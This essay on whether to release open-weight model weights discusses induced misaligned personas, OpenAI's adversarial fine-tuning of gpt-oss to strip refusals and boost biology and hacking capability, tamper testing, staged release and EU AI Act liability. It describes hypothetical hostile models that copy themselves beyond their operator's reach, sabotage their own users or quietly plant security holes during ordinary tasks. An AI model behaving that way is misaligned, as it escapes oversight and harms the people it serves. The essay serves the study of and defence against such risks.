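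Induced misaligned characters are probably not the missing evidence, even though they let anyone with the weights give a model hostile motives. A person who adds a persona direction can normally remove it, so any harm is misuse, which the framework already covers. The experiments with misaligned characters produced malicious text and bad advice, but none showed a model escaping from the person running it. Strong steering also makes models incoherent, which would probably hinder them in long tasks. Closed models can be made misaligned too, as Betley and colleagues showed by fine-tuning GPT-4o.

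Someone who starts a hostile model may not be able to stop it. If a capable model has access to other computers, it could do damage before its operator notices, or copy itself somewhere the operator can't reach. The developer of a closed model could detect this and shut the model down, while the developer of an open-weight model could do neither. The operator may not have wanted a hostile model, because emergent misalignment can appear after fine-tuning on flawed data. Concordia AI and Z.AI list accidents in which ordinary fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards, but this is different from a model becoming actively hostile.

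The present evidence favors leaving this risk out of release decisions, but it comes mostly from models that only answered questions, so it is weak evidence about models that can work by themselves for hours. Waiting for evidence from released models would be a poor policy, because it would then be too late to withhold their weights. A developer could instead test its own model before release by inducing misaligned personas in it and giving it tools in a closed environment.

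### How OpenAI tested altered versions of gpt-oss

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025 are the best-documented example of a developer attacking its own open-weight model. OpenAI ran them because, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a risk assessment should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, based their tests on an imagined attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not train such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, and they trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

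The aim was to find out whether an altered version could reach what OpenAI calls High capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On a test requiring long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%, but it remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

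Removing refusals made no difference to the hacking tests, because the original model had never refused them. Extra training helped only slightly, and the improvement was within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, where a model had to carry out every step of an attack, all versions and o3, a closed OpenAI model used for comparison, scored 0% unless they received hints.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that no altered version had reached High capability in either area. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. The researchers did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what those models could already do, which would make gpt-oss's marginal risk smaller than it looked. But they acknowledged that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so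 a skilled attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR counts eight as implemented and says OpenAI only partly addressed another important one, which asked for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore see how the altered models scored but not what score would have stopped the release. METR's review was also narrow and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

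### Testing for character as well as compliance

OpenAI's tests measured what the altered model could do and whether it would do it when asked. They were not designed to find out whether someone could make the model hostile. That was a sensible priority, since most misusers need only a compliant model, but it leaves the risk from persona directions unmeasured.

Casper and colleagues argue that developers should test open-weight models against every kind of tampering, including fine-tuning, steering, editing the weights directly, removing parts of the network and merging it with other models. When they wrote, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported testing even adversarial fine-tuning before release. They warn that without common standards, developers could pass weak tests with superficial safeguards.

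Casper and colleagues also explain why such standards are hard to write. The result of a fine-tuning attack depends on its data, learning rate and length, and there are too many combinations to test them all. Researchers also measure the effort of an attack in different units, such as training steps or computing time. Thousands of training steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence that survives them may still be weak. Casper and colleagues therefore want large standardised comparisons of attacks and defences, which could show which attacks a developer needs to run and which are redundant.

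A test with persona directions would fit into such a programme. The table shows what it could add to a test that only removes refusals.

| Version of the model | With harmful requests | With harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| As released | Does it refuse? | How often does it cause harm by mistake? |
| Refusals removed | How much dangerous help can it give? | Does it still behave like the original? |
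| Misaligned persona added | Does the character comply? | Does it do harm that nobody asked for? |
| Both changes | Does the character sabotage its own user? | Is it more harmful than with the persona alone? |

A refusal-removal test mostly uses harmful requests, so it would miss a model that quietly plants a security hole while fixing someone's website. To catch this, testers would have to give the steered model tools and ordinary jobs. They would also need a harmless direction of equal length for comparison, because any strong steering can cause mistakes that look like sabotage.

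Finding no harm would be weak evidence of safety if the testers had tried only one direction, since most plausible directions have little effect. The developer should say how many directions it tried and how it chose them. Even a thorough search would probably take much less compute than the attack OpenAI simulated, because it involves no retraining.

### Full release, partial release and no release

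A developer that finds a problem does not have to choose between publishing the weights and keeping them secret.

| Option | Who can steer the model | What the developer can still do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone with suitable hardware | Publish advice and new versions | Mistakes are permanent |
| Staged release | A few people at first, everyone at the end | Stop before the last stage | Useful access comes later |
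| Vetted access | Approved people, if they get white-box access | Choose who gets access | Fewer independent researchers |
| No release | The developer's own staff | Correct or withdraw the model | Outsiders lose the benefits of openness |

Releasing weights has considerable benefits. Concordia AI and Z.AI point out that open weights let people keep sensitive data on their own computers, adapt models to languages that large companies neglect, and check a developer's claims. Defenders can run the models on their own systems to look for vulnerabilities. Open weights also spread control over AI beyond a few wealthy companies and countries, which matters to anyone who thinks concentrated power is itself a danger.

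Safety research also depends on white-box access, especially research on persona directions. Lu and colleagues developed activation capping on open-weight models, and Vetter and colleagues used such models to study misaligned characters. If all developers had kept their weights private, only their own staff could have done or checked this work.

Research on persona directions doesn't always need the most capable models. Most of the studies used models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, so the research could continue if developers withheld the weights of a few exceptionally dangerous models. Researchers would then be less sure whether the findings hold for those models, but developers could reduce this uncertainty by letting vetted outsiders repeat the main experiments on them.

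A developer can use staged release to catch a problem before the weights are public only if testers in the early stages can find it. Z.AI staged its release of GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people gained access, including through an online service, and Z.AI published the weights last. An online service can reveal misuse through prompts, but its users can't add persona directions. A developer worried about induced characters would therefore need to give some testers white-box access before publishing the weights.

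Casper and colleagues describe a more technical compromise, in which users run part of a model on their own computers while the developer keeps the remaining layers on its servers. The developer could then monitor for misuse and revoke access. This arrangement would probably not prevent steering, because users could still change the activations in the layers they run. It also slows the model down, and attackers might reconstruct the developer's layers.

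*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that how open a model is should depend on its demonstrated safety. It also warns that if companies decide this individually, one can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A single developer that withholds its weights therefore achieves most when its model is well ahead of other open-weight models, and much less when an equally capable one is already available. Governments could coordinate these decisions, but Zhang finds that official bodies have no clear procedure for deciding when to restrict a release, even though they recognise such restrictions as one of the strongest safeguards.

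### Legal responsibility for an altered model in the EU

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Someone who alters a model can become the provider of a new one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the alteration uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, treats that figure as a rule of thumb and the basic test as whether the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models).

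Persona steering falls far below the computing threshold. The law firm Freshfields reports that if the original model's training computation is unknown, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. On a processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the 103-second extraction in *Painless Activation Steering* would use about 10¹⁷ operations, less than 1/300,000 of the lower threshold.

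A person who adds a misaligned character to a model is therefore very unlikely to become its provider. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the Commission promises to consider each case individually, so a regulator might argue that the new character significantly changed the model's systemic risk. But steering doesn't change the weights, and the FAQ leaves open whether steering counts as modifying a model. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes later guidance in which responsibility also depends on who has operational control. This might matter for a company that hosts a steered model for others.

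Misuse can be illegal even if the person responsible isn't a provider. Fraud laws still apply, and the AI Act separately bans certain manipulative or deceptive practices. Violating that ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The original developer has more extensive duties if its model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It must test the model adversarially, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, even if it releases the weights under a free licence. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* lists the possibility of removing safeguards as a factor that can influence systemic risk, so the developer has a legal reason to examine altered versions. These duties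 already apply. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that it did not postpone the obligations for general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026.

In practice, EU law puts most of the responsibility on the developer before release and very little on someone who later alters the model using little compute. It is less clear who would be liable for the resulting harm, and Concordia AI and Z.AI treat that as an open question.

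### When an induced character should change the decision

How much a hostile character matters depends on what the model can do. For a model that can act by itself, a rough estimate is

expected harm per task = chance it attempts harm × chance it succeeds × damage if it does

A capable model that rarely attempts cyberattacks can be far more dangerous than a weak one that often does. If adding a persona makes a weak model attempt a cyberattack in 62% of tasks but the model can never complete one, the expected harm from cyberattacks is zero. A stronger model that attempts an attack in only 2% of tasks and succeeds half the time would complete one in 1% of tasks. These numbers are invented, but gpt-oss did score 0% on the simulated networks without hints.

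Persona induction should rarely affect the decision to release a weak model's weights. With a misaligned persona, the model may write vicious text or give bad advice, and an operator could use it to manipulate people, but anyone who wants such a character can already get one by prompting an uncensored model. Withholding another weak model would protect almost nobody and would give up the benefits of openness.

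If a model can carry out cyberattacks by itself, someone could remove its refusals and order it to attack. That alone might be reason enough to withhold the weights, so persona directions may not affect the decision. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos to vetted partners because of its hacking ability, without needing an argument about its character.

Persona induction changes the decision only when a developer would accept the risk from a compliant copy but not from a hostile one. This could happen if a new defence made refusals very hard to remove but did not prevent a hostile character from causing harm during harmless tasks. It could also happen if a model were only moderately useful to criminals, who have other tools, but many businesses left it running unattended with access to their systems. A hostile copy, made deliberately or by careless fine-tuning, could then harm people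 who never asked it for anything dangerous.

Such cases may be uncommon now, but Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 6 to 12 months. If that gap holds, developers will soon have to decide whether to publish the weights of models with abilities like those that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. Before publishing, they should steer the model toward misaligned personas and test it with access to tools. If the steered model does serious damage that nobody requested, the developer can limit the weights to vetted testers while it looks for a remedy, and still publish them later.
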